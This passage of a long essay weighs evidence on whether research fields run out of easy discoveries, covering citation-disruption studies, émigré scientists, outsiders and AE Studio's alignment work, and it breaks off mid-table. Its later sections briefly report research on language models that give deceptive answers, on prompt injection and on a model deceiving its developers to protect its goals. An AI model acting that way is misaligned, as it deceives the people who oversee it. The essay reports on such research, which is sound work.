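Other researchers leave economic growth aside and look at citations. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They wanted to know whether each one had replaced the work before it or built on it, so they looked at what later authors cited over the next five years. Let F be the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. The paper's disruption score, called the CD index, is

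CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

The score is 1 if all of these later works cite the paper but none of its references, and −1 if all of them cite both. With F = 6, B = 2 and R = 2, it is 0.4. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), a preprint of the study, reports that the average score fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010 in the social sciences, and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Science Media Centre Spain (2023) pointed out that the absolute amount of disruptive work stayed about the same. The average fell because the number of other papers grew so much.

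Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that missing data explain most of the trend. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. A fault in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with that score from the original charts, although the averages included them. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers and 100 patents listed without references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents had them. Such gaps are more common in older records. When Holst and colleagues removed all entries with no listed references, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

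Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the critics had used a worse database. Compared with the original study's database, it contained about three times as many works without references, including editorials, obituaries, *For Dummies* guides and books by Dr. Seuss. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, 48 were also in the original study's database, which recorded the references correctly for 45 of them. When Park and colleagues added the critics' correction to their analysis, disruptiveness still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, roughly the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel prize.

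The reply shows that some decline is real, but its fall of 0.082 is much smaller than the preprint's falls of 0.36 and 0.48. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the later analysis also adjusts for other changes in citation habits, but the steep curves that made the study famous probably overstate the change.

In February 2026, a team including Park, Leahey and Funk listed 105 studies of the question. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) reports that the large majority found a decline. Many of these studies share databases and use versions of the same index, so they are not 105 independent tests, but some relied on patent text or product similarities. The exceptions were often young or fast-changing fields. For example, fetal surgery became more disruptive, and so did economics papers that used machine learning after 2010. The evidence for AI is mixed.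 One study found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, while another found that AI patents became less disruptive over the two decades to 2020.

A reliable score for alignment would be hard to calculate. The index needs five years of later citations, and much of the field's work is more recent than that. Many alignment researchers also publish on blogs and forums, where references are often informal or absent. A database that included those posts would have the problem Holst and colleagues described, and the field could look highly disruptive just because its citations are poorly recorded.

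### The burden of knowledge

Research can also get harder because, as a field accumulates knowledge, each new generation must study for longer before it can add anything. Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 paper. Researchers can also cope by specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. Benjamin Jones found that inventors were getting older at their first patent and that research teams were growing, both of which fit the theory. Fort and colleagues note that he used a model to connect these trends to economic growth and did not test the connection in the data.

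The burden of knowledge is different from fishing out, because a field that takes ten years to learn could still have plenty of discoveries left, and one that takes very little study could have only hard problems left. In a young field the burden should be light, so the theory predicts that newcomers will reach the frontier sooner than in an old one. That makes the work more open to people without long training but does not make the results more valuable.

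Needing little preparation is a larger advantage in alignment than in a field without a deadline. Over a 40-year career, someone who needs one year of preparation has 39 productive years, and someone who needs six has 34, which is only 13% fewer. If both have just ten years before AI systems become too capable to correct, the first has nine productive years and the second has four, which is less than half as many.

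The burden is lighter for some topics than others. Theoretical work such as Christiano's on self-reference draws on a century of mathematical logic, and a newcomer to alignment theory has to learn much of it. Experiments on language models require programming and some machine learning, but the literature on any one question may be only a few months old. It can also grow quickly. Early in 2025, a student could catch up on emergent misalignment by reading one paper, but by the end of the year there were more than a dozen others.

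## What happens to a field when many people enter it?

Fields usually get older as they get bigger, so long-run figures on research productivity can't separate the effects of age and size. Someone thinking of joining alignment mainly needs to know how adding people affects a field's output. Some researchers have studied this by comparing numbers of papers and authors as fields grow. Others have looked at political upheavals that sent experts into a field for reasons unrelated to the state of the research.

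### Papers and authors in growing fields

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, followed six fields from their early years. For each year, they counted the papers on the topic and the authors who were publishing on it for the first time. In every field, the two numbers roughly followed a power law:

new papers = C × (new authors)^α

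C is a constant that sets the scale. If α is 1, papers increase in proportion to new authors. If α is above 1, a year with twice as many new authors has more than twice as many papers, so papers per new author rise as the field grows. If α is below 1, papers per new author fall as the field grows.

| Field | α | Papers per new author when new authors double |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | 1.37 | up 29% |
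| Carbon nanotubes | 1.32 | up 25% |
| Cosmological inflation (a theory of the early universe) | 1.28 | up 21% |
| Cosmic strings (a rival theory) | 1.13 | up 9% |
| H5N1 influenza (bird flu) | 0.87 | down 9% |
| Prions (the proteins behind mad cow disease) | 0.78 | down 14% |

Bettencourt and colleagues read an exponent α above 1 as a sign of new opportunities, and one below 1 as typical of a dying subject. Bird flu doesn't fit this, because in 2008 the field was very young and growing fast. Biomedical papers often have long author lists, and if those lists get longer as a field grows, α falls even when the research is going well.

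The exponent can also be too high, because it compares the number of papers by all authors with the number of first-time authors only. Suppose each person in a field writes one paper a year. If the field grows from 100 new and 100 established authors to 200 new and 600 established ones, the number of new authors doubles while the number of papers quadruples. α comes out as 2, although nobody has become more productive.

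Cause and effect are hard to separate too. Quantum computing had an exponent α of 1 until about 1994–95, when it rose to 1.37. Around that time, Peter Shor and Lov Grover published algorithms showing what a quantum computer could do better than an ordinary one, and experimenters ran the first small demonstrations. These breakthroughs probably attracted people and gave them more to write about. α is therefore not the same as λ in the idea production function, because λ describes what happens when researchers are added and the stock of ideas stays fixed.

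Quantum computing and nanotube research had higher exponents than theoretical physics, which Bettencourt and colleagues had thought one might expect to come first because a new group needs almost no equipment. They suggested that heavy funding and media attention might explain this. Alignment has had plenty of both since ChatGPT, so its paper count could easily grow faster than its headcount even if good problems were no longer easy to find.

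*Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015) examined co-authorship. In almost every field, the number of links between co-authors grew as a power of the number of authors, with exponents mostly between 1.05 and 1.38, so links increased faster than authors. The exception was cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear energy at room temperature, where the exponent was about 1 and links grew roughly in proportion to authors. Successful fields seem to become more connected as they grow, which may help newcomers find collaborators, but co-authorship links don't measure the value of the work.

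### Large fields and famous papers

A field could keep producing plenty of papers and still make less use of them, because nobody has time to read them all. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects, with 1.8 billion citations between them. It measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year.

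In larger fields, the ranking of the most-cited papers changed less from year to year. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each subject every year and measured the correlation with the next year's ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was about 0.25 in a field that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that published 100,000. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The less-cited half's share fell from 44% to just over 20%.

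New papers also became less disruptive as fields grew. When a field published 1,000 papers a year, 49% of them scored above zero on a measure like the CD index. The share fell to 27% at 10,000 papers a year and 13% at 100,000. The gaps in reference data that Holst and colleagues found may distort these scores too, but the citation rankings are a separate measure.

Chu and Evans think that readers and reviewers with too much to read judge a new paper by its relation to work they already know, so authors present their ideas as extensions of famous papers. New ideas also compete with each other for attention, so a good one has less chance to build a following gradually. Experienced researchers are affected too. When a field was ten times larger, each citation made by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1%.

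Part of the pattern comes from age and from differences between subjects. In a supplement to the paper, Chu and Evans compared each subject with itself, adjusted for the passing of time, and found that a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The unadjusted figures imply a rise of nearly 0.25 for each tenfold increase, so size alone probably accounts for a little over a third of that rise.

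Alignment is at the small end of this range. Even if 1,000 researchers each wrote three papers a year without co-authors, the field would publish only 3,000. At 35% annual growth, the field would take about eight years to grow tenfold, though AI tools that help people write papers could shorten that. On these figures, a new alignment paper should still have a fair chance of changing what others work on.

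But alignment researchers submit much of their work to machine-learning conferences, where it competes for reviewers with the rest of AI research, and artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data. Chu and Evans acknowledge that progress might happen in smaller specialities than those they could measure. If so, a newcomer's chances depend on whether the people whose attention matters for the work focus on alignment papers or try to keep up with all of machine learning.

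A field can keep advancing while its list of most-cited papers stays the same. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, published in 1976, describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample. It has ranked first every year since 1982, but Chu and Evans themselves point out that the field has hardly been stagnant.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

The collapse of the Soviet Union let economists study a sudden arrival of researchers. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from the West for decades, and their specialities had diverged. In the late 1980s they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the collapse, about 1,050 of them emigrated, including 336 to the United States.

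Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared Americans whose earlier work overlapped with Soviet specialities and Americans whose work did not. Hardly anyone had expected the collapse, so the Americans had not chosen their specialities with this competition in mind. In simplified form, their equation was

papers in a year = personal average + year effect + experience effect + θ × overlap × after

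"After" is 1 from 1992 onwards and 0 before, so θ measures how much more the overlapping group's output changed than everyone else's.

With overlap measured as a correlation, θ was −0.13, meaning that a mathematician with perfect overlap would publish 0.13 fewer papers a year than one with none. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, compared with an average of 6.8 per mathematician. Few people were close to perfect overlap, though. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the correlation ranged from about zero to 0.63. Borjas and Doran also used mathematicians' earlier careers to predict their output. Between 1992 and 1999, the most exposed quarter of Americans published about a fifth fewer papers than predicted. They also published fewer highly cited papers.

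Young mathematicians did worst. Compared with no overlap, perfect overlap roughly tripled the rate at which those with less than ten years' experience stopped publishing. There was no clear effect on those with at least 20 years' experience.

These comparisons don't show whether American mathematics as a whole gained, because θ leaves out anything that helped or harmed everyone equally. Borjas and Doran therefore estimated how many papers Americans would have published without the émigrés, using one method for the years up to 1999 and another for the longer period.

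| Papers per year | Predicted without émigrés | Americans' actual papers | Émigrés' papers | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | 9,246 |
| 1992–2008 | 7,548 | 7,399 | 432 | 7,831 |

Neither total differs significantly from the prediction. Borjas and Doran conclude that the Americans' output shrank and that the émigrés filled the gap. The figures to 1999 support this, but the longer series is less clear. In that series, the Americans published 149 fewer papers a year than predicted, with a standard error of 167, so their output may not have fallen overall. In that case, the émigrés' papers would have added to the total.

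The best explanation for the losses is that the number of faculty jobs barely changed. Mathematics departments that granted PhDs had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and the leading departments shrank. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians find positions, and all refused. Journal space and readers' time were also limited.

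American mathematicians did learn from the new arrivals. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years to a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and found that Soviet researchers had already done a lot of work on such questions. The share of American citations going to Soviet research roughly tripled. On average, though, these benefits did not make up for the competition among people in the same speciality.

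### German Jewish chemists in the United States

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. After some of the dismissed scientists moved to the United States, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields of chemistry, according to *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014).

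A 2013 draft by Moser and colleagues explains the comparison in more detail. They identified 26 émigré professors and sorted chemical patents by US patent office class. In 60 classes, at least one émigré held a patent. The control group was another 106 classes with patents by other German chemists but none by émigrés. The counts exclude the émigrés' own patents. After 1933, the average number of patents by American inventors rose from 149 to 287 a year in each émigré class, but only from 218 to 249 in each control class. After adjusting for other differences, they found that each émigré class gained about 75 extra patents a year.

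Émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. To address this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had held patents before 1933, when those chemists could not have been planning for life in America. This method gave a larger increase, of 71%. One possible reason is that anti-Semitism had kept émigrés out of the most promising fields, in which case the simpler comparison understated the increase. The estimates were less certain when Moser and colleagues allowed each class to continue its earlier trend, and many single-year figures were no longer statistically significant.

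The increase is also too large for 26 professors to have caused it alone. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to 4,500 a year, or about 3,000 after allowing for patents that appear in more than one class. Only 13 of the professors held American patents, and they held 157 in total over 50 years. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors' fields also indicate where many younger and less famous refugees worked. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of a wave of immigration than about how much one additional chemist contributes.

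Most of the gain came from people new to the émigrés' fields. About 58 additional American inventors a year entered each émigré class, and 44 of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Inventors who were already active became no more productive. The knowledge may have spread through the émigrés' collaborators. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards, most without an émigré co-inventor.

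### Why the results differ

Both studies found that established researchers did not benefit on average. Their totals differ, partly because they counted different people. Borjas and Doran's totals cover the émigrés and Americans who had published before 1990. They leave out Americans who started later, the kind of group that produced most of the gain in chemistry.

Borjas and Doran looked at students separately. Those with a Soviet adviser published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than others. But only about 3% of students had one, and students whose American advisers worked in Soviet-style specialities did worse than before. Borjas and Doran roughly calculate that the net effect was slightly negative. They measured output per student, so the émigrés may still have attracted more people into mathematics.

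The other main difference is how much room there was for new people. An academic mathematician needs a university post and space in a journal, and neither increased much in the 1990s. The number of patents was not fixed, and a chemist could work for a company. The chemists also had longer to influence their field. The increase in patents was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, after the émigrés had trained Americans who went on to train others.

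Like chemistry, alignment has a growing number of jobs. Its workforce doubled in three years, while mathematics faculties grew by 2% in four. But as in mathematics, people compete for existing jobs and for the attention of a small number of experienced researchers. If a funder will pay for ten jobs regardless of who applies, an extra applicant who gets hired adds only the difference between their work and that of the person they replace. If the funder creates an eleventh job for a good applicant, the field gains all of that person's work.

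Alignment's newcomers differ from those in both cases. The Soviet mathematicians and German chemists were experts who knew things that Americans did not. Most graduates of alignment fellowships have learned the subject from people already in the field, so they add labour but less new knowledge. They are more like the Americans who took up the émigrés' chemistry and needed someone to learn from. If experienced supervisors are scarce, doubling the number of newcomers may do much less than double the useful work.

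The choice of topic also matters. In mathematics, the losses fell mostly on people who worked on the same topics as the émigrés. An eighteenth follow-up on emergent misalignment is more likely to duplicate or displace someone else's paper than a study of a question nobody has taken up.

None of these studies measures progress directly. The most common number of papers for an American mathematician between 1978 and 2008 was one, and the most common number of citations was zero, so many of the papers counted may have had little influence. Patent counts also miss important work. Moser and colleagues chose chemistry partly because émigré physicists, including those who built the atomic bomb, did research that was often secret and rarely patented. A count of alignment papers would also miss some work, because AI companies do some of their safety research on unreleased models and don't publish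 all of it.

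## Do outsiders solve problems that insiders miss?

An outsider is someone trained and established in a different field, such as a neuroscientist who takes up alignment. The German émigrés who changed American chemistry were not outsiders in this sense, because they were already chemists. The physicists who moved into biology in the mid-twentieth century are a famous example, but they are weak evidence of an outsider's usual chances, because few people remember the physicists who moved and found nothing. Studies that try to measure those chances seem to conflict. Outsiders have done well in public contests and in biomedical fields that had lost a leading scientist, but across science, researchers have less impact the further they move from their earlier work.

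### Problems posted to the public

Companies post research problems on InnoCentive, a spin-off from the drug maker Eli Lilly, and offer prizes for solutions, usually after their own scientists have tried and failed. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 of these problems. Each came with a two- or three-page statement that included the criteria for a solution. Anyone could enter, and the companies judged entries without knowing who had sent them. On average, 241 people opened a problem's full statement and 10 submitted an entry. The companies declared 49 of the problems (30%) solved.

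Jeppesen and Lakhani asked entrants how far the problem was from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it), with 4 as the boundary. They compared 39 winners with 281 losing entrants. After adjusting for hours of work and other differences, they found that each additional point on the scale raised the chance of winning by about 3.3 percentage points. They describe this as a 3.3% rise in the odds, which would be a much smaller effect, but their regression coefficient is only consistent with a rise in percentage points.

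One explanation for outsiders' success is that a problem can be hard from one point of view and easy from another. A circle, for example, has a simple equation in terms of distance and angle from its centre, but a more awkward one in terms of horizontal and vertical position. In one contest, a protein crystallographer solved a toxicology problem with methods that were routine in her own field. In another, a company wanted a food-safe polymer delivery system, and four people won with four different mechanisms. The winners included an aerospace physicist and someone who ran a small agricultural business.

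The statistical evidence is weaker than these stories suggest. The unadjusted correlation between distance and winning was only 0.09. This implies that winners rated their distance from the problem at about 3.3 on the scale and losers at about 2.8, so the typical winner was still working inside the boundary of their own field. When Jeppesen and Lakhani excluded team entries, the effect was no longer statistically significant. People who thought a problem was too far from their expertise probably never entered, and Jeppesen and Lakhani expect that beyond some point, more distance would lower the chance of winning.

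They also found that women, whom they treated as outsiders to the scientific establishment, were more likely to win. About 8% of the women who entered won at least once, compared with 6% of the men. The women may have brought different perspectives, or they may have entered only when they were confident of their answer.

### When a leading scientist dies

Outside of contests, outsiders have to decide for themselves to enter a field where other people are already famous. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used titles, abstracts and keywords to group papers into small subfields around each scientist's recent work, then compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientist had lived.

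After the death, the scientist's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The former co-authors had written only about a tenth of the papers, so the total rose by around 5%, not a statistically significant increase. The additional papers by others were often highly cited.

| Citation rank among papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
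|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | down 3% (not significant) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | up 13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | up 26% |
| Top 1% | up 38% |

Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, though few were beginners. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer ideas and cited literature from outside it. Their papers added to earlier work more often than they overturned it.

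Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Papers by non-collaborators increased by 13% after the death of a more highly cited scientist, but by only 4% after the death of a less cited one. The dead scientists had not generally kept outsiders away by controlling funding or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on National Institutes of Health grant review panels, and only three edited journals.

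These outsiders typically came from other parts of biomedicine, because Azoulay and colleagues could identify authors only if they worked at American medical schools or had federal health grants. The outsiders' total output did not rise, which suggests that their new papers replaced others they would have written elsewhere. The subfields gained good papers, but it is much less clear that science as a whole benefited.

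### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, looked at what happens to researchers who change direction, using millions of papers and patents. For each paper, they compared the journals in its reference list with the journals its author had cited before. If a and b are lists showing how often the old and new work cite each journal, the size of the move is

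pivot = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A pivot of 0 means the author cites the same mix of journals as before, and 1 means no overlap. Someone who used to cite journals X and Y equally, and now cites Y and Z equally, has a pivot of 0.5.

The larger the pivot, the less impact the new work had. Hill and colleagues found this penalty in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it had grown over five decades. Papers with large pivots were also less likely to be published, so a comparison of published papers probably understates the penalty.

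Hill and colleagues also found a penalty among researchers who moved into work on COVID-19, a completely new subject in 2020. Although nobody had much experience with it, people whose earlier work was closer to it still had an advantage.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier draft thought the draft should have explored the benefits of pivoting more. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields, and suggested that the timing of rewards might explain part of the penalty. If the benefits of a move take ten years to appear, judging it by the first few papers will understate its value.

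*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) makes this defence less convincing. It found that people who applied for a PhD in a new discipline were less likely to be admitted than other applicants. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce exceptional research. There was some evidence that a recommendation letter from someone who published in the new discipline removed about three quarters of the disadvantage in admissions.

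On the other side, *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* found that the most surprising successes came from scientists who took the ideas of one discipline to an audience in another. The study measured how improbable each published paper's combination of ideas was, and papers with more improbable combinations were more likely to have an outsized impact. It could not include papers that reviewers had rejected, so it is better evidence of where great successes come from than of how often such moves succeed.

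### The best attempt and the average attempt

Most of the conflict comes from comparing the best attempt with the average one. A company that posts a problem on InnoCentive needs only one entry that works. Of roughly 1,640 entries, 75 won, or fewer than 5%, so the average entry failed there too. The losing entrants spent an average of 33 hours each, at almost no cost to the companies. Hill and colleagues measured the average result of moving, which is what matters to the person who moves.

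The people in the two studies also had different reasons for trying something new. InnoCentive users can skip any problem they have no idea how to solve, so the entrants are mostly people who think they already have a suitable method. Researchers change fields for many other reasons, such as a job or a grant.

Outsiders can be useful to a field even when each of them is less likely to succeed than an insider. Suppose ten insiders all take the same approach to a problem. There is a 20% chance that the approach can work, and if it can, each of them has a 50% chance of making it work. Each insider has a 10% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 20%, because if the approach can't work, they all fail. An outsider with an unrelated method might have only a 3% chance of success. An eleventh insider would raise the group's chance by about 0.01 percentage points,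 while the outsider would raise it by 2.4.

The advantage of having many outsiders try a problem depends on whether someone can recognise a correct answer. If ten outsiders each have an independent 3% chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. But if nobody can tell which of their ten proposals is right and a funder picks one at random, it has only a 3% chance of being correct.

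### Which alignment problems suit outsiders?

Outsiders should therefore be most useful when insiders are stuck on a problem for a reason they share, and when the problem can be stated briefly and solutions are easy to test. It also helps if the outsider already has a method that works elsewhere. Nearly three quarters of InnoCentive's winners based their entries at least partly on existing solutions, their own or other people's.

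Many questions in alignment do not meet the first of these conditions, because nobody has tried them yet and so the usual methods have not failed. An outsider's unusual method has no advantage on these questions, and a lack of background still slows the outsider down. A newcomer with ordinary training in machine learning is probably a better choice for these easy problems. Whether the other conditions hold varies a lot between topics.

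| Alignment problem | Short, clear statement? | Cheap test of success? |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce a known fault, such as flattery, in an open model | Yes | Yes, but a good score may not carry over to other situations |
| Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | Yes | Yes, by trying to get the knowledge back |
| Prove a theorem about self-referential reasoning | Yes, for a logician | Yes, by checking the proof |
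| Detect deception in a model that hides it | Partly | Only on models that researchers know to be deceptive |
| Show that a superintelligent system will be safe before training it | No | No |

The first row is the closest to an InnoCentive contest, and Anthropic has used ten faults of this kind to test AI agents as researchers. Even there, testing a solution is less reliable than in chemistry. A company that wants a substance to stabilise an enzyme can add a candidate and see whether the enzyme survives, whereas an alignment benchmark usually stands in for situations that nobody can safely try.

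How far an outsider has to move from their old field also matters. A machine-learning engineer who takes up alignment will keep citing many of the same papers, so the move is small. A neuroscientist has to move further and will probably need a collaborator who knows alignment.

### AE Studio's bet

The software consultancy AE Studio has deliberately bet on outsiders. It had already used its profits to fund work on brain–computer interfaces. In late 2023, when it had about 150 staff, it announced that it would also take up alignment, and cheerfully agreed with anyone who thought it had "no business getting involved in alignment". It argued that researchers had explored only a small part of a vast range of possible approaches, so it would take "many shots on goal" with neglected ideas.

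The announcement listed ten of these, including copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy, training models on brain signals, and lobbying the government to fund alignment research. Two AE Studio engineers with no background in alignment had already won the best paper award at a 2022 workshop on machine-learning safety. Their paper presented a framework for studying prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. This problem suits outsiders well because anyone can see whether an attack works.

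A programme that bets on neglected ideas, like a contest, depends on many attempts. If each idea has an independent 1% chance of being important, ten of them give about a 10% chance that at least one is, and it takes about 70 to reach even odds. The programme therefore needs to test each idea with few resources and recognise quickly which ones work. AE Studio says it provides researchers with engineers, managers and computing power for this purpose.

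Testing an idea from another field can take little time. Neuroscientists studying empathy have found that the brain represents oneself and other people in partly overlapping ways, and that people with more overlap tend to be more altruistic. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to create a similar overlap in language models. They gave a model pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether the prompt referred to the model itself or to someone else, then trained it to make its internal activity more alike for the two. Training three models five times each took about 65 minutes in total.

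The test was a story in which a would-be burglar asks which room contains an expensive object. After training, the smallest model's rate of deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2%, and the two larger models' rates fell from 100% to 9.3% and 2.7%. These are large effects for an hour of training, and the idea came from another field. But misdirecting a burglar in a short story is very different from the deception that alignment researchers fear most, in which a capable model deceives its developers to protect its own goals.

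Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that about 15 full-time equivalents work on the programme and lists three papers from it. One is the overlap paper, another applies ideas from mechanics to language models, and the third studies what models report about their own experience. None uses brain–computer interfaces, although three of the original ten ideas did.

AE Studio's most prominent result came later, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduced GRAM, a method for isolating dangerous knowledge inside a language model. Normally, any piece of training text can change any part of the network. With GRAM, text about a dangerous topic, such as advanced virology, changes only a small extra module, which the developer can later remove. Removing it should leave a model much like one that was never trained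 on the topic.

A good test of whether dangerous knowledge has been removed from a model is to compare it with a second model trained without the dangerous text. AE Studio reports that the two matched for models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. It also reports that further training in simulated attacks did not bring the knowledge back, whereas the same attack almost completely undid a leading method for making models forget. The International Conference on Machine Learning selected the paper as a spotlight in 2026.

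GRAM was a collaboration between outsiders and insiders. Eight of its eleven authors were at AE Studio, but two were at Anthropic, which also supplied computing power. One of those two, Alex Cloud, had developed the underlying technique, gradient routing, with other alignment researchers in 2024. AE Studio's founding list had already included lending experienced engineers to alignment researchers who had more good ideas than time. GRAM is therefore better evidence for pairing outsiders with insiders than for expecting outsiders to find neglected ideas themselves.

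GRAM has attracted some interest from possible users. A procurement marketplace run by the US Defense Department's AI office has approved it for possible contracts. AE Studio's newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* reported that Anthropic had named GRAM as a promising way to make openly released models safer. But when Anthropic described the research in July 2026, it called the results preliminary. It had not used GRAM in any production models and was not sure it ever would.

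## Did molecular biology and computer science run out of easy discoveries?

Molecular biology and computer science have grown from small, young fields into large, mature ones, so their histories give some idea of how long easy discoveries last. In both fields, experts became confident that a whole class of discoveries was exhausted or out of reach. Many were wrong, though a newcomer with few resources could not always have made the new discoveries.

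### Viruses in a dish

Molecular biology explains living things by the molecules inside them, especially DNA. Much of its early work came from an informal network of biologists around Max Delbrück, which the encyclopedia article *Phage group* describes. Delbrück, a German physicist, moved to the United States in 1937. In 1941 he began spending summers at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, with Salvador Luria, a physician who had fled fascist Italy.

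They studied phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. From 1917 onwards, Félix d'Herelle had worked out how to detect and grow them using little equipment. A researcher spreads bacteria on a dish of jelly, adds some diluted virus and waits overnight. The bacteria grow into a cloudy layer, with a clear spot wherever a single virus started killing them, so counting the spots gives the number of viruses. A phage reproduces in about half an hour, whereas fruit flies take about ten days and maize takes months.

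Luria and Delbrück's best-known experiment, published in 1943, shows how much biologists could learn from such simple methods, in this case some glassware and an idea from statistics. A few bacteria always survive a phage attack, and biologists disagreed about whether contact with the virus made them resistant or whether they had already mutated by chance. Luria and Delbrück grew many small cultures separately, exposed each to phages and counted the survivors. If contact caused resistance, every culture should have had roughly the same number of survivors, with a variance about equal to the mean. If the mutations happened before contact, the counts should have varied much more, because a culture with an early mutation would contain many resistant descendants. The variance was many times the mean, so the mutations had come first.

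Delbrück also made the field easier to enter. In 1944 he persuaded colleagues to concentrate on seven phages that infect one strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, so that they could compare results across laboratories. In 1945 he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, which taught the methods in about three weeks and ran every year until 1970. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, took it at 49. Another physicist, Seymour Benzer, took it in 1948 and within a decade was mapping mutations inside a single gene. Both men came from outside biology, and the course taught them the field's methods before they tried to contribute.

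The sociologist Nicholas Mullins traced the group's growth in *The development of a scientific specialty* (Mullins, 1972). In his account, a specialty starts with a few people who agree on which problems matter. They form a network, then a cluster of teachers and students at a few institutions, and finally a specialty with its own jobs. In the last step, as Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* summarises it, the students become successful themselves and the cluster disperses because one institution can't contain it.

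Open language models give alignment researchers cheap shared material, and the field's training fellowships serve a purpose similar to the phage course. But phages stay the same, so someone who took the course in 1960 could build directly on measurements from 1945, whereas companies replace language models every few months.

### Stent's announcement

Gunther Stent, who had trained in physical chemistry, took the phage course in the same year as Benzer. *Gunther S. Stent's centennial* (Hargittai, 2023) describes him as a refugee from Nazi Germany and a follower of Delbrück. In his 1968 *Science* essay "That Was the Molecular Biology That Was", Stent divided the field's history into a romantic phase, a dogmatic phase and an academic phase, the last of which had already begun. He thought the field had answered its great questions and that mostly details remained.

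Stent had good reasons for this. The field's central question was how genes store information and pass it on. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, and by 1966 biochemists had worked out the whole genetic code, which matches three-letter stretches of DNA to the building blocks of proteins. Others agreed with Stent, including a molecular biologist who told Web of Stories, an archive of filmed interviews, that in the 1960s the problems had seemed solved in outline and the rest routine.

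People outside the group disagreed. *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (Olby, 1990) quotes British experts who wrote, in the same year as Stent, that biology was as dynamic and productive as physics had been in the first quarter of the twentieth century. They gave much of the credit to new tools from physics.

Some of those who thought the easy work was over moved to new subjects. Stent turned to neurobiology in mid-career and, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography, Volume 2* (1998), worked out how a leech's nerves control its swimming and heartbeat. Benzer took up the behaviour of fruit flies. Sydney Brenner, who had helped to discover how cells carry genetic messages, wrote in 1963 that nearly all the classical problems of molecular biology would be solved within a decade, and began to study a small worm. Research on the worm and on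 the flies led to Nobel prizes. The three scientists' belief that their field was nearly finished was partly mistaken, but it gave them a good reason to start work elsewhere.

### How new tools reopened the field

Important surprises came almost at once. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore found an enzyme that copies genetic information from RNA back into DNA, which most biologists had thought never happened. In 1977 two groups found that genes in complex organisms are often split into pieces, separated by long stretches that the cell cuts out of the RNA copy. Over the next four decades, four new methods also changed what an ordinary laboratory could do.

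| Method | Date | Main source | What became cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1972–73 | Enzymes that bacteria use against phages | Copying a chosen gene inside bacteria |
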